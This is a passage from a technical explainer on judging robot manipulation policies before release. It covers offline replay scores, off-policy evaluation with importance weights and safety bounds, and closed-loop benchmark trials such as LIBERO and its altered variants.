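The correlation between action error and success was −0.88 for ACT. But more demonstrations both lower the error and raise success, so the two would be correlated even if the replay gave no other information about success. Cowling simulated this by letting success depend only on the number of demonstrations, and the simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones. Among networks trained on the same demonstrations, none of the correlations was distinguishable from zero. A developer who already knew that the candidate was trained on 200 demonstrations and the current policy on 100 would therefore have learned little from the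 replay.

Some of this is due to noise in the trials. Most networks had only ten trials, and when Cowling tested the same network twice, the number of successes differed by two on average. If two seeds are nearly equally good, no replay score could reliably predict which will do better in so few trials. But the SmolVLA seeds really did differ. Of the four networks trained on 200 demonstrations, one got the arm moving in all ten of its trials and another in only two, though their action errors differed by about 1%.

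Across families, policies with lower action error tended to succeed less often. At 200 demonstrations, the correlation between action error and success was +0.90 over the five rows of the table. Untrimmed Diffusion Policy had the lowest error in the study and succeeded in 3 of 110 trials. ACT had the highest error and, at 200 demonstrations, the highest success rate.

The different values of H explain part of this. Cowling also suggests that ACT avoids the penalty for choosing a valid motion different from the operator's because it tends to average the possible motions. But that should lower ACT's error, which was the highest. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both have a horizon of 50 steps. Their errors at 200 demonstrations were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of trials and π0.5 in 73%.

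### Why recordings cannot show an arm that never starts

Nearly all of that difference came from trials in which SmolVLA's arm stayed in its rest pose. When the arm started, the success rates were 71% and 73%. Across all training set sizes, SmolVLA failed to start in 47% of trials, and untrimmed Diffusion Policy failed to start in 96%. ACT and π0.5 always started.

Each demonstration opens with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, during which holding still is the right prediction. In a replay, the frames after the pause show the arm moving toward the ball, and the policy proposes sensible motions from there. On the real robot, the arm moves only when the policy moves it, so if the policy holds still, the next image shows the arm still at rest and the policy holds still again. The replay contains no frame in which the arm has been waiting for ten seconds, long after it should have moved.

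Cowling cut the pause from the start of every demonstration, which removed 17% of all frames, and trained Diffusion Policy again. The arm then failed to start in 15 of 150 trials, compared with 106 of 110 before. In a comparison matched by seed and number of demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The replay scores got slightly worse despite this improvement, although the two sets of held-out frames are not strictly comparable. Cowling also retrained a network on the untrimmed demonstrations and tested it alongside the trimmed ones. It still failed to start in 9 of 10 trials, so a change in the equipment did not cause the improvement.

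It is less clear why only some policies learned to wait. Diffusion Policy predicts 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the pause, so in many of its training examples the robot only stood still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds ahead, which usually includes the first movement. But π0.5 predicts about as far ahead as Diffusion Policy and learned from the same untrimmed recordings, and it never froze.

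An arm that stands still is seldom dangerous, but the same gap in the data also hides dangerous failures. A careful operator doesn't press the gripper against a glass or drop the ball behind the basket, so the recordings contain no frames of these situations, and a replay cannot show what the policy would do in them. More held-out demonstrations from the same operator would not help, because the operator would avoid the same situations again.

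Replay predicted performance much better for the part of the task that the recordings cover. SmolVLA's action error was barely correlated with how often the arm started (−0.18) but strongly correlated with success once the arm had started (−0.81).

These results come from one task in one laboratory, and the lighting was dimmer in the trials than in the recordings. Cowling ran only the final network from each training run on the arm, so the study cannot show whether the action error could have been used to choose the best point to stop training.

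### Do other studies agree?

The doubts about validation loss are older. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained policies on simulated tasks and ran the saved networks 50 times each at regular intervals during training. Picking the network with the lowest validation loss, or simply the last one, gave a success rate 10 to 100% below that of the best network. (Cowling cites this as 50 to 100% "on the robot", but the measurements come from simulation.)

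They also held out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10%. On a task of fitting a square nut over a rod, the best network succeeded in 80.7% of runs, and the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. Picking the best of many noisy results inflates the first figure, but by far less than the 78-point gap. The validation loss reached its minimum early in training and then rose, while the success rate kept rising for a long time.

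In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) looked for a replay score that better predicts success on a real robot. They trained 281 policies to pick up a network cable with a five-fingered hand and plug it into a socket, and ran about 1,700 trials. They computed 67 replay scores for each policy they had tried on the robot, including validation loss, many kinds of action error and the smoothness of the predicted path. They accepted a correlation with success only if it remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and kept its sign when they left out any one policy.

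Only five scores passed, all for inserting the plug and all within one family of 21 networks. The five measured how short, slow and smooth the hand's predicted path was, and they were so similar that they amounted to one score. Their correlations with success ranged from −0.70 to −0.80, compared with +0.08 for validation loss. None of the 67 scores predicted how often the hand would pick up the cable, probably because those failures begin at first contact, which a replay doesn't reproduce. Smoothness would also be a risky score for the ball-picking arm, because a policy that predicts no movement has the shortest and smoothest path possible.

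Replay looks much better in *WorldToken* (2026), which compared 50 policies on 23 simulated household tasks. The rank correlation between held-out action error and success was −0.98. Those policies differed mainly in network size and the amount of training data, up to 2,900 demonstrations per task, and both action error and success usually improved as these grew. Among more similar policies, lower error did not always mean higher success. Letting a policy look back over ten steps instead of five reduced its action error by about 4%, yet success fell from 50.7% to 48.3%. Choosing between a current policy and a slightly changed candidate is usually closer to this comparison of similar policies.

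Another experiment in the same paper shows that a small error can make a run fail. The robot had to sort three blocks and press a button. One policy got the blocks into the right order in 99 of 100 runs but completed the task in only 13, because in nearly all the other runs it didn't push the button down the required 5 millimetres. Such an error would barely change an average over the whole run.

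### Scoring only the critical moments

Huang and colleagues address that problem with a score called Critical Interval MSE, which leaves out most of each recording. It averages the squared difference between proposed and demonstrated actions over only the moments that decide the outcome. When an arm carries a bottle across a table, its exact path hardly matters, but two competent operators will choose different paths. An average over the whole recording can therefore be dominated by this stretch, even though it needs less precision than the brief grasp.

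An AI model that can interpret video first marks the critical stretches of each held-out recording, such as those where the robot makes contact, grasps something or lines up one part with another. The evaluation program then combines the policy's overlapping predictions the way the robot's controller would. It also allows small differences in timing, so a policy that closes the gripper one step later than the operator doesn't get a large error. The final score is the median error over the marked frames.

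On 27 policies in a simulator, the rank correlation with success improved from −0.61 for the ordinary squared error to −0.87 for the new score. Restricting the score to critical stretches, without the other two changes, produced most of this gain (−0.78). The policy with the lowest ordinary error had a success rate 42.5 percentage points below that of the best policy, which the new score correctly identified. For five policies that differed only in the amount of training data, the ordinary error gave an almost reversed ranking (+0.90), and the new score mostly corrected it (−0.70).

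The results on a real arm are less convincing. Huang and colleagues tested four tasks, each once with new surroundings and once with new objects, and compared four policies in each of the eight settings. The new score ranked the policies perfectly in four settings. A random ranking of four policies would be perfect one time in 24, so this is probably not luck. But in each of the other four settings, the new score and the ordinary error both ranked the same inferior policy first, and for unplugging a plug in new surroundings, the new score's ranking was partly reversed (+0.40).

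For two of the four tasks, different people recorded the training data and the held-out data, and the results were weaker. Differences in personal style count as errors in a replay score, so held-out recordings should come from the same operators as the training data. This makes the test more precise but also narrower. Huang and colleagues warn that the score can be misleading when a policy solves the task in a valid way that no demonstration shows, and that it suits short tasks better than ones that need planning or memory.

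This method would not have detected the arm that never starts. Leaving out the opening pause removes the advantage of standing still, but in the remaining frames an operator has already brought the arm to the ball.

### Where replay is useful

Cowling recommends using action error to decide when to stop training. ACT's error was within 2% of its final value after 20,000 to 40,000 of 100,000 steps, so the remaining steps did little to improve its predictions on unseen demonstrations. Diffusion Policy's error with 100 or 200 demonstrations was still falling at the end, which suggests it needed more training, although validation loss would have led to the opposite conclusion.

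Replay also catches broken training runs. A wrong list of training recordings or a faulty training recipe tends to produce an action error very different from that of similar networks. Replay reveals this in minutes, before the policy moves a real arm, which saves time and may prevent damage. The error should be compared only with that of policies of the same type and the same H, since Cowling's rankings across types were nearly backwards. A normal score gives no bound on the rate of unsafe runs, because the formulas for test runs count whole runs as safe or unsafe, and a replay never produces a run of the candidate.

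The third use is to check how a candidate policy responds at a moment already known to cause trouble. Cowling proposes giving each policy the opening frames, before the arm has moved, and checking whether its joint targets would start the arm moving in under a second. Nobody has yet shown that this predicts how often the real arm starts, but the test checks for the failure that the average error did not reveal.

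The developer can do the same with logs of accidents. If the current policy once knocked over a glass, the sensor log contains the situation just before contact, which careful demonstrations lack. The developer can feed those frames to the candidate policy and check the actions it outputs. The recorded action is the wrong one, so the test needs a rule for acceptable actions, such as keeping the gripper a certain distance from the glass. If the policy chooses its actions partly at random, the developer needs to run it many times on the same frame. If 100 independent runs produce no dangerous action, the zero-failure bound puts the chance of one at that frame below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

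That figure covers one frame and one proposal. If the candidate would steer away from the glass, the rest of the log doesn't show what would happen next, and the robot might hit something else a second later. Methods that reweight logged runs are meant to estimate such outcomes from old data, but they require the probability that each policy would choose the recorded actions. Without those probabilities, the developer has to run the candidate from the moment before contact, on the robot or in a simulator.

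## Estimating the new policy from sequences recorded under the old one

A robot in daily use records far more runs than a test programme can. If the ball-picking arm makes 100 pick-ups a day, its logs hold about 3,000 runs after a month, each with a known outcome. The current policy produced all of these runs, but *off-policy evaluation* uses them to estimate how often the candidate would succeed or do harm, without running it. The method counts outcomes, rather than comparing actions as a replay test does, and gives more weight to runs that the candidate would have been more likely than the current policy to produce.

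### Reweighting the logged runs

Suppose a glass stands between the arm and the basket. The current policy passes it on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in 20%. In 1,000 logged runs, the arm knocked the glass over in 80 of the 800 left passes and 2 of the 200 right passes, an accident rate of 8.2%. The candidate would pass on the left 10% of the time and on the right 90%. Left passes are therefore eight times too common in the log, and right passes are 4.5 times too rare. If each left pass counts as an eighth of a run and each right pass as 4.5 runs, the accidents add up to 80 × 0.125 + 2 × 4.5 = 19 in 1,000 runs, so the candidate's estimated accident rate is 1.9%.

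Nearly half of that estimate comes from two runs. With one more accident on the right, it would be 2.35%.

For a whole sequence, the weight is the probability that the candidate would produce it, divided by the probability that the current policy would. Each probability is a product of the starting-state term b, the world's responses T and the policy's choices π. The terms b and T are the same for both policies, so they cancel, leaving

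w = [π_new(a₁ | s₁) / π_old(a₁ | s₁)] · [π_new(a₂ | s₂) / π_old(a₂ | s₂)] · …

with one ratio for each step. This is the *importance weight*. If R is the outcome of a run, such as 1 for harm and 0 for none, the estimate for the candidate is the average of w · R over the logged runs. It is correct on average, because a sequence that appears in the log with probability P_old and counts with weight P_new / P_old contributes in proportion to P_new. The developer doesn't need to know how a glass responds to a push, only how likely each policy was to choose each recorded action.

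### Actions the old policy never takes

The method works only if the current policy, π_old, gives a positive probability to every action that the candidate, π_new, might take in the same state. This is called the *support condition*.

If the current policy had always passed on the left, the log would hold 1,000 left passes with about 100 accidents. Each pass would get a weight of 0.1, and the estimated accident rate would be 1%. But the candidate passes on the right in 90% of runs, and the log would have no information about those, so the candidate's true accident rate could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

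*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) notes that without full support the method underestimates the candidate's performance. This error is cautious when the measured outcome is success, but if the outcome is harm, it makes the candidate look safer than it is. A developer can avoid that danger by scoring safe runs as 1 and harmful ones as 0. In the example, the estimated share of safe runs would then be only 9%, too low for anyone to release the candidate. Another warning sign is that the weights average 0.1, when they should average about 1.

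### Long runs

Even with full support, the weights become unusable as runs get longer. Suppose that at each step the current policy takes the right action half the time and the candidate always takes it. A logged run of 10 steps matches the candidate only if the current policy chose correctly at every step, which happens in 1 run out of 1,024. That run has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and all the others have a weight of zero. With 1,000 logged runs, there is a 38% chance that none matches and the estimate is zero, however good the candidate is. Over 300 steps, only about one run in 2 × 10⁹⁰ would match.

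Importance weighting works better when the policy update is small and the task is short. If the current policy takes the candidate's action 99% of the time, about 1 in 20 runs of 300 steps matches the candidate at every step. At 514 steps, the average length of a ball-picking demonstration, about 1 in 175 runs does.

### A release rule with a guarantee

Thomas and colleagues turned these estimates into a rule for releasing a policy:

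1. Set the lowest acceptable performance, usually that of the current policy, and the permitted error rate δ, for example 5%.
2. Divide the logged runs into a small part and a large part. Thomas and colleagues use one fifth and four fifths.
3. On the small part, search for a single candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test that follows.
4. On the large part, calculate the candidate's weighted outcomes and a lower bound on its performance that is valid with probability 1 − δ.
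5. If the bound reaches the required level, release the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the current policy.

The fourth step can't use the binomial bounds for test runs, because a weighted outcome can be far larger than 1. One of the bounds that Thomas and colleagues offer cuts every weighted outcome off at a cap c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. For n runs, it is

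average − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2 · ln(2/δ) · s² / n)

where s² is the variance of the capped outcomes. The developer has to choose c without looking at these n runs, and Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the test data for that purpose.

The formula implies that larger weights require more logged runs. If the candidate in the ten-step example always succeeds, it would take about 60,000 logged runs to show with 95% confidence that it succeeds more than half the time, compared with five successful trials on the robot.

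A t-test or a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, needs fewer runs. Both rely on approximations, though, so they can exceed the permitted error rate. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe".

The rule was tried on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Using the capped bound and 900 logged runs, the algorithm found an improvement that passed the test. When it also kept the candidate close to the initial policy, 400 runs were enough. With 50 runs, it never changed the policy. A version that repeatedly updated the policy released a policy that performed worse than required in fewer than 0.6% of cases, when up to 5% was permitted.

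### Why the data must be split

The data used to choose a policy can't also be used to test it. A policy that imitates the few luckiest runs gives those runs large importance weights, so its estimated performance is high even if the luck would not repeat. Only one candidate is tested on the held-out data, because each additional one would add another chance of a false pass.

The risk of a bad release accumulates over repeated updates. The 2015 paper put the chance of at least one bad release in k updates at no more than 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to kδ. At δ = 5%, the limit for a year of monthly updates is therefore 60%. To keep it at 5% for the whole year, a developer would need a δ of about 0.4% for each update.

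Each update should also have fresh test runs. In their experiments, Thomas and colleagues let the repeated version of their method reuse old runs, because discarding them would have made the bounds much looser. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover this version after the first policy change, because earlier tests then influence later candidates. The low error rate on Mountain Car suggests that the reuse did little damage there.

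### Testing for harm separately

A candidate can perform better on average and still do more harm. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, generalised the rule to any harm that the user can measure. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a(D) is the policy the algorithm returns, and g measures harm, where values above zero are unacceptable. To prevent an update from increasing accidents, g can be the candidate's accident rate minus the current policy's. The user must be able to recognise an accident in a log but doesn't need to know any policy's accident rate. Each kind of harm can have its own g and δ.

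*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment. A policy calculated how much insulin a simulated person with type 1 diabetes should inject before a meal. The harm was low blood sugar, with large penalties for dangerously low levels. The experiment compared a Seldonian algorithm with an algorithm that had no safety test. The second algorithm included a penalty for low blood sugar in its objective and returned the policy with the best importance-weighted estimate. It often proposed policies that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it could improve the treatment with one to five months of data.

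The result is less encouraging for robots than it looks, because each sequence was one day with only a few meals, while a ball-picking run has hundreds of steps. The algorithm also used approximate bounds, so the group calls it "quasi-Seldonian". The 2017 paper says that exact bounds tend to need too much data to be practical, but argues that a shortage of data does not justify returning to a method without any guarantee.

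*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Berducci and Grosu, 2022) brings the design closer to robotics by giving each safety requirement its own limit. In its simulated example, a cart balances a pole and has to pass under an obstacle. The pole must not fall or hit the obstacle, and the cart must stay on its track. Keeping the pole comfortably upright is desirable but is not a safety requirement.

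*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the same split and safety test to language models. The test doesn't need importance weights because the candidate can generate answers to the held-out prompts. A robot developer would have to run the candidate policy to get equivalent data. The paper's test measures harm with a trained model, so the guarantee applies to that model's scores.

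### What the guarantee covers

Like the bounds for test runs, the guarantee limits how often the procedure errs, not the share of released policies that are bad. If a developer tests 100 candidates that are all worse than the current policy, about five may pass, and all the released policies will then be bad. "No Solution Found" counts as safe because the developer can keep the current policy, which is reasonable only if that policy is acceptable.

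The requirement applies to an average over runs, so a candidate that breaks fewer glasses overall can pass even if it breaks more in dim light, unless the developer tests for that separately. The requirement also covers only the harms that someone defined.

The calculation also assumes that the starting states and the world's responses stay as they were when the robot recorded the logs. If they change, the guarantee is only approximate, according to Thomas and colleagues. For example, if someone moves the lamp or buys heavier glasses after the last logged run, b or T changes and no longer cancels.

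Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) use a similar test in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* to decide when a policy still in training is ready to deploy. They train the policy on one part of the logs and use the other part to estimate a bootstrapped lower bound on its performance. Repeated checks against the same held-out logs would again raise the chance of a false pass.

### Changing only part of the policy

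*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes an option between releasing the candidate and keeping the current policy. Where the evidence is weak, the new policy abstains and leaves the decision to a safe default or an expert. The algorithm uses half of the data to find the policy with the best estimated results, along with others that do nearly as well. It then builds policies that abstain wherever one of these others disagrees with the best, and uses the second half of the data to choose among them. For the arm, this might mean using the candidate for most layouts but the current policy when a glass is close to the ball.

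The support condition is a number here, κ, the lowest probability with which the old policy chose either of the two available actions. If κ is half as large, the same guarantee needs about four times as much data. The theory covers single decisions, such as whether to give a patient a treatment. A robot that switched policies halfway through a run could reach states that neither policy had reached in the logs, and the theory doesn't address this.

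*Conformal policy control* limits how far the new policy can move from the old one. In Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), *Conformal Policy Control*, the released policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a | s), β · π_old(a | s))

A very small β gives the old policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. In the glass example, β = 2 leaves the left pass at 0.1 and cuts the right pass from 0.9 to 0.4. Once these two values are rescaled to sum to 1, the arm passes on the right in 80% of runs, compared with 20% under the old policy and 90% under the new one.

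The algorithm starts with a small β and raises it in steps. At each value, it reweights the harm recorded under the old policy and adds an allowance for the worst possible outcome in the next case. It stops before the total exceeds the user's limit α. At run time, the system can draw actions from one policy and randomly reject some of them, so the developer doesn't have to retrain anything.

This guarantee is weaker than a 95% bound on a particular release. It keeps harm near α on average over possible calibration datasets, so harm from any one release may exceed α. The bound also includes a term that grows if replacing a single data point would change β a lot. Prinster and colleagues also assume that the old policy already meets the limit and that the mix of situations stays the same. They prove the guarantee for exact weights, which are too slow to compute, so they use approximations in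 practice.

None of their experiments used a physical robot, though in one the algorithm chose which records to learn from in a table of robot-arm measurements. In another, a language model designed sequences that had to satisfy a set of rules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the rules. With a loose limit, it found slightly better sequences than without one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In a robot run, each action also affects later situations. Treating the whole run as one action would avoid that problem, but the run's probability ratio would again be a product over hundreds of steps.

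### Why robot logs rarely fit

Importance weighting requires the probability of every recorded action, which robot logs rarely include. If a person steered the arm, nobody knows how likely the operator was to move the gripper exactly as recorded.

Many policies also return the same action every time they get the same input. If the current policy does this, it gives one action probability 1 and all others probability 0, so the log can be used to evaluate the candidate only where both policies choose exactly the same action. Joint targets are real numbers, so two separately trained networks will hardly ever output identical ones.

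Adding random noise to both policies makes the ratios well defined, but long runs still require a very large number of logs. For example, each of the six joint targets might get independent noise with a standard deviation of one degree at every frame, while the candidate's targets differ from the current policy's by only 0.05 degrees. By a common rule of thumb, about 2,200 logged runs of 514 frames would then give as much information as one run of the candidate. The noise can also cause accidents when the robot is near a glass.

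Importance weighting can be used with camera images if the log contains the action probabilities, because the ratios depend only on what each policy received as input. But images make it hard to estimate missing probabilities and to learn a model of the world in which to run the candidate, since such a model has to predict future images.

### Ranking policies by classifying actions

*Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for evaluating policies that contain a *Q-function*, a network that estimates the chance of success after each possible action. The robot takes the action with the highest estimate. The method uses neither importance weights nor a model of the world.

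Irpan and colleagues call an action *feasible* if a perfect policy could still complete the task afterwards, and *catastrophic* if not. (A catastrophic action in this sense may be harmless, such as dropping the ball out of reach.) Every action in a successful run must have been feasible. Actions in failed runs could be either, because the mistake may have come later. A good Q-function should therefore give high values to actions from successful runs and lower ones to many of the rest. The simplest score is

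average Q-value in successful runs − average Q-value in all runs

They tested it on a real robot arm that grasped objects from a bin using camera images. The log contained 4,000 attempts, 40% of them successful, and none of its objects appeared in the final trials. Across 15 policies with real success rates from 17% to 91%, the score's rank correlation with success was 0.94. A competing score based on the same Q-functions had done about as well in simulation (0.81 and 0.78, against 0.76 and 0.77) but reached only 0.50 on the real arm.

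The score ranks policies without estimating their success rates, so it can't show that a candidate meets a safety requirement. The tested policies also had widely varying success rates, which made them easier to rank than a current policy and a small update would be. The method assumes that mistakes on the logged states are a good guide to mistakes on the states the candidate would reach. Irpan and colleagues call this a strong assumption, which is more reasonable when the logs are varied. The score becomes less useful when outcomes depend more on chance. In the video game Pong, its correlation with success fell from 0.75 to 0.58 when the game repeated the previous action a quarter of the time instead of using the policy's chosen action. The method also can't score policies without a Q-function, such as ACT or Diffusion Policy.

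### Learning the candidate's value from logs

A developer can instead train a separate Q-function for any candidate. Deng, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFQE*, do this for policies that use cameras. For each logged step, their program looks at the next recorded input and asks the candidate what it would do there. It then trains the network so that

Q(input, recorded action) ≈ γ · Q(next input, candidate's action)

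where γ, at most 1, discounts later success. At the last step of a run, the target is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Information about the outcome thus passes backwards through the run one step at a time, and the method needs neither a long product of ratios nor the old policy's probabilities. The estimate for the candidate is the average Q-value of its first actions from the logged starting states.

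On simulated tasks of up to 520 steps, the estimates had an error of 5.63%. The best competing method, which ran the candidate inside a learned video model of the world, had an error of 54.4% because its mistakes built up over the run. Each group of ten tasks had 750 logged runs: 500 human demonstrations and 250 runs by partly trained policies. Deng and colleagues also tested the method on a real SO-101, a low-cost arm, and it was again more accurate than the video models. A second AI model judged from the final image whether each logged run had succeeded, and it agreed with the simulator on 97.4% of the additional simulated runs.

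The approach assumes that the starting states in the logs resemble those in use, and that the policy's input contains everything relevant to what happens next. If a ball is hidden behind the gripper in one run and missing in another, the images may be identical, and the network then has to give both the same value. An error of 5.63% may be small enough to choose between very different policies, but it is far too large to check whether harm occurs in fewer than 1% of runs. The method also gives a point estimate without a confidence bound.

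Estimates can also be biased when a robot keeps retrying a task. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (2026) points out that a robot may drop an object, recover and try again until the operator stops the run. Progress then goes up and down, and a log that ends at the time limit doesn't show whether the next attempt would have worked. The paper proposes a two-stage calculation to reduce this bias, and tests it on two simulated tasks and on human demonstrations for one real task.

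The support condition also applies to learned values. If the candidate would pass the glass on the right and no logged run did, the Q-function still returns a value for that action, extrapolated from left passes. An average importance weight far below 1 would at least have revealed the gap. *Physical AI* therefore concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select policies but cannot validate behaviour that the logs don't support.

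## Running the policy from unseen starting states

Logs can't show what a candidate policy does in situations the old policy never reached, so the developer eventually has to run the candidate. A closed-loop trial lets the developer count outcomes directly, but how informative the count is depends on how the tester chose the starting states.

### A trial protocol

To test the ball-picking arm, a tester first writes down the range of situations to sample, including where the balls may lie, how bright the room may be and what else may be on the table. A program draws 200 starting states from this range and saves them. Before the first run, the tester sets the time limit, defines success and harm, and decides what to do if a camera fails. The candidate policy and the current policy then each run once from every saved state, and the tester counts every outcome, including runs that time out.

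In a simulator, a seed number determines which states the program draws. Wang and colleagues kept their practice, selection and test placements apart by giving each its own range of seeds. *NS-VLA* (2026), which compares policies on altered versions of standard tasks, used one seed to draw 100 test cases for each group of tasks and a second seed to draw 200 more. The additional cases followed a plan registered in advance, so the decision to add them could not depend on whether the first results looked good.

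Testers also need rules for handling technical failures and duplicate records. *CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026), which describes a test that interrupts robots partway through a task, reports rerunning every trial that failed for technical reasons. This prevents a tester from discarding unwelcome results as equipment faults. *RoboSeed* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports duplicate records for 101 of the 10,030 cases in one of its tests, and in three of those cases the records disagreed about whether the run had succeeded. Which records were kept could change the overall score by only 0.03 points. But in a 200-run test for rare accidents, a single disputed record could raise the upper bound on the accident rate from 1.5% to 2.3%.

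### Fixed and fresh test states

The LIBERO benchmark has 40 simulated tasks in four groups of ten. One group varies the layout, one the object to fetch and one the goal, while the fourth, LIBERO-10, has longer tasks with several steps. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations and 50 fixed starting states for testing, so laboratories can compare policies on identical layouts. Because these states are public, a policy that learns by trial and error can also be trained on them.

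One released policy had done so, on the LIBERO-10 tasks. Wang and colleagues ran it from the official states and from 500 fresh placements, and did the same with the version from which the practice had started:

| | Official test states | Fresh placements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 14.6% | 20.0% | −5.4 points |
| After practice | 87.4% | 76.0% | +11.4 points |

The 11.4-point difference after practice understates the effect of training on the test states, because the official states were harder to begin with. The starting version did 5.4 points worse on them than on fresh placements. If they had stayed 5.4 points harder, the practised policy would have scored 76.0 − 5.4 = 70.6% on them. It actually scored 87.4%, so the estimated effect is

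(87.4 − 76.0) − (14.6 − 20.0) = 16.8 points

The 95% interval runs from 9.8 to 23.4 points.

This calculation assumes that the official states would have stayed harder by the same number of points, even though the policy had become far better at the tasks. If they had stopped being harder, the effect would be 11.4 points. If they had stayed harder by the same odds ratio, it would be about 19 points. The leak's effect is large under each assumption, but the policy really did improve a lot, from 20% to 76% on placements it had never seen.

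Fixed states can mislead even when nobody has trained on them. Wang and colleagues' own policy for the layout tasks gained 7.4 points on fresh placements after twelve rounds of practice, but only 0.4 points on the official states, so a developer testing only on the official states would have seen almost no progress. They don't explain the gap, but the fresh placements may have resembled the practice placements more closely than the official states did, since the same sampler produced both sets of placements.

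### Moving away from the training conditions

Because LIBERO's official states are so close to the training layouts, Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO, which changes one thing at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. The position test swaps objects' places. In 2025, they found the collapse in three policies, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5.

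Newer policies have mixed results. *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026) presents a policy called PatchWAM, and *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) presents one that reasons before it acts. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the four task groups.

| Policy | Positions swapped | Task changed | Instruction reworded | Appearance changed |
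|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| π0.5 | 20.8 | 0.8 | 95.8 | 96.0 |
| PatchWAM | 8.8 | 5.0 | 96.8 | 80.8 |
| Reasoning model | 57.5 | 57.4 | 73.3 | 60.2 |

PatchWAM succeeded in 98.4% of runs on the unaltered tasks, so even a 2026 policy that rarely fails under standard conditions can depend on objects being in their usual places. The high scores in the last two columns are weaker evidence of generalisation, because rewording an instruction or repainting a bottle leaves the layout and the task unchanged, and a policy that repeats a memorised motion still succeeds. The reasoning model scores much higher with new positions and tasks but lower with the two milder changes. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports averages of 42% with swapped positions and 48% with changed tasks, which are also much better than the 2025 policies' results.

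Some of π0.5's failure on changed tasks comes from how testers ran it. According to *RageVLA*, the score depends on which instruction the tester gives the policy. An independent test that used the instruction stored with each altered task gave π0.5 a success rate of 26% instead of 1%.

RageVLA's own policy averaged 72% over all five kinds of change, against 53% for π0.5. On tasks that involved putting a named object in a basket, it succeeded in 94% of runs with swapped positions and in 86.5% when the target was 28 centimetres from its usual place. Its training set contained more than 130,000 generated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects in new places. Swapped layouts are therefore ordinary for this policy, though not for π0.5. Its score on them is still useful for a release decision, because the robot may well encounter such layouts in use, but it doesn't measure how the policy performs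 in situations outside its training.

LIBERO-Plus makes smaller changes of more kinds. It contains 10,030 altered versions of the 40 tasks, and a policy runs once on each. *DIVA* (2026) lists seven types of change with the number of versions for each. For example, a camera change alters the camera's position, angle or field of view, and a layout change adds distracting objects or moves the target. The next table gives success rates, in percent, for three policies trained only on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations. The figures for OpenVLA-OFT, a 2025 policy, appear in *PLaW-VLA* (2026). Ma and colleagues tested a version of ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) describes the third policy.

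| What changes | Versions | OpenVLA-OFT | ABot-M0 | ΔWAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm's starting pose | 1,550 | 31.9 | 60.8 | 96.2 |
| Camera | 1,599 | 56.4 | 65.7 | 60.9 |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 74.2 | 79.1 | 58.4 |
| Instruction wording | 1,537 | 79.5 | 83.9 | 91.2 |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 75.8 | 90.2 | not given |
| Background textures | 1,076 | 93.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 88.7 | 94.9 | 86.8 |

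OpenVLA-OFT's total success rate is 69.6%, and ABot-M0's is 80.0%, down from 96.75% on the standard tasks. ΔWAM's reported total of 87.8% doesn't fit the rates in the table, because with the usual mix of changes, even perfect success under image noise would bring the total to only 83.4%. *E0.5* (2026) reports 88.8%, with 84.4% for camera changes and 83.7% for changed starting poses, so the weaknesses of the older policies are not inherent in the tasks.

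Policies with similar overall success rates can perform very differently under specific conditions. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports an overall success rate of 69.2% for its policy, almost the same as OpenVLA-OFT's. But under changed lighting, its policy succeeds in 53.5% of runs, compared with 88.7% for OpenVLA-OFT. From changed starting poses, it succeeds in 68.4%, compared with 31.9%. OpenVLA-OFT would therefore suit a robot beside a window, where the light changes, and the *Leap-VLA* policy would suit one in a windowless workshop where people often leave the arm in odd positions.

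The number of versions makes the totals look more certain than they are. With 10,030 runs, chance alone would move a total by less than one point, but every run is a variation on the same 40 tasks. Each policy also runs only once on each version, so the test can't show whether a success would happen again.

### States that only mistakes create

In most of these tests, a run starts with the gripper empty and the objects resting where someone placed them. After a bad grasp, the ball may be rolling away, jammed under the gripper or lying behind the basket. The policy may never have trained on such states, and the held-out starting states don't include them either. They come up in testing only if something goes wrong during a run, which seldom happens with a good policy.

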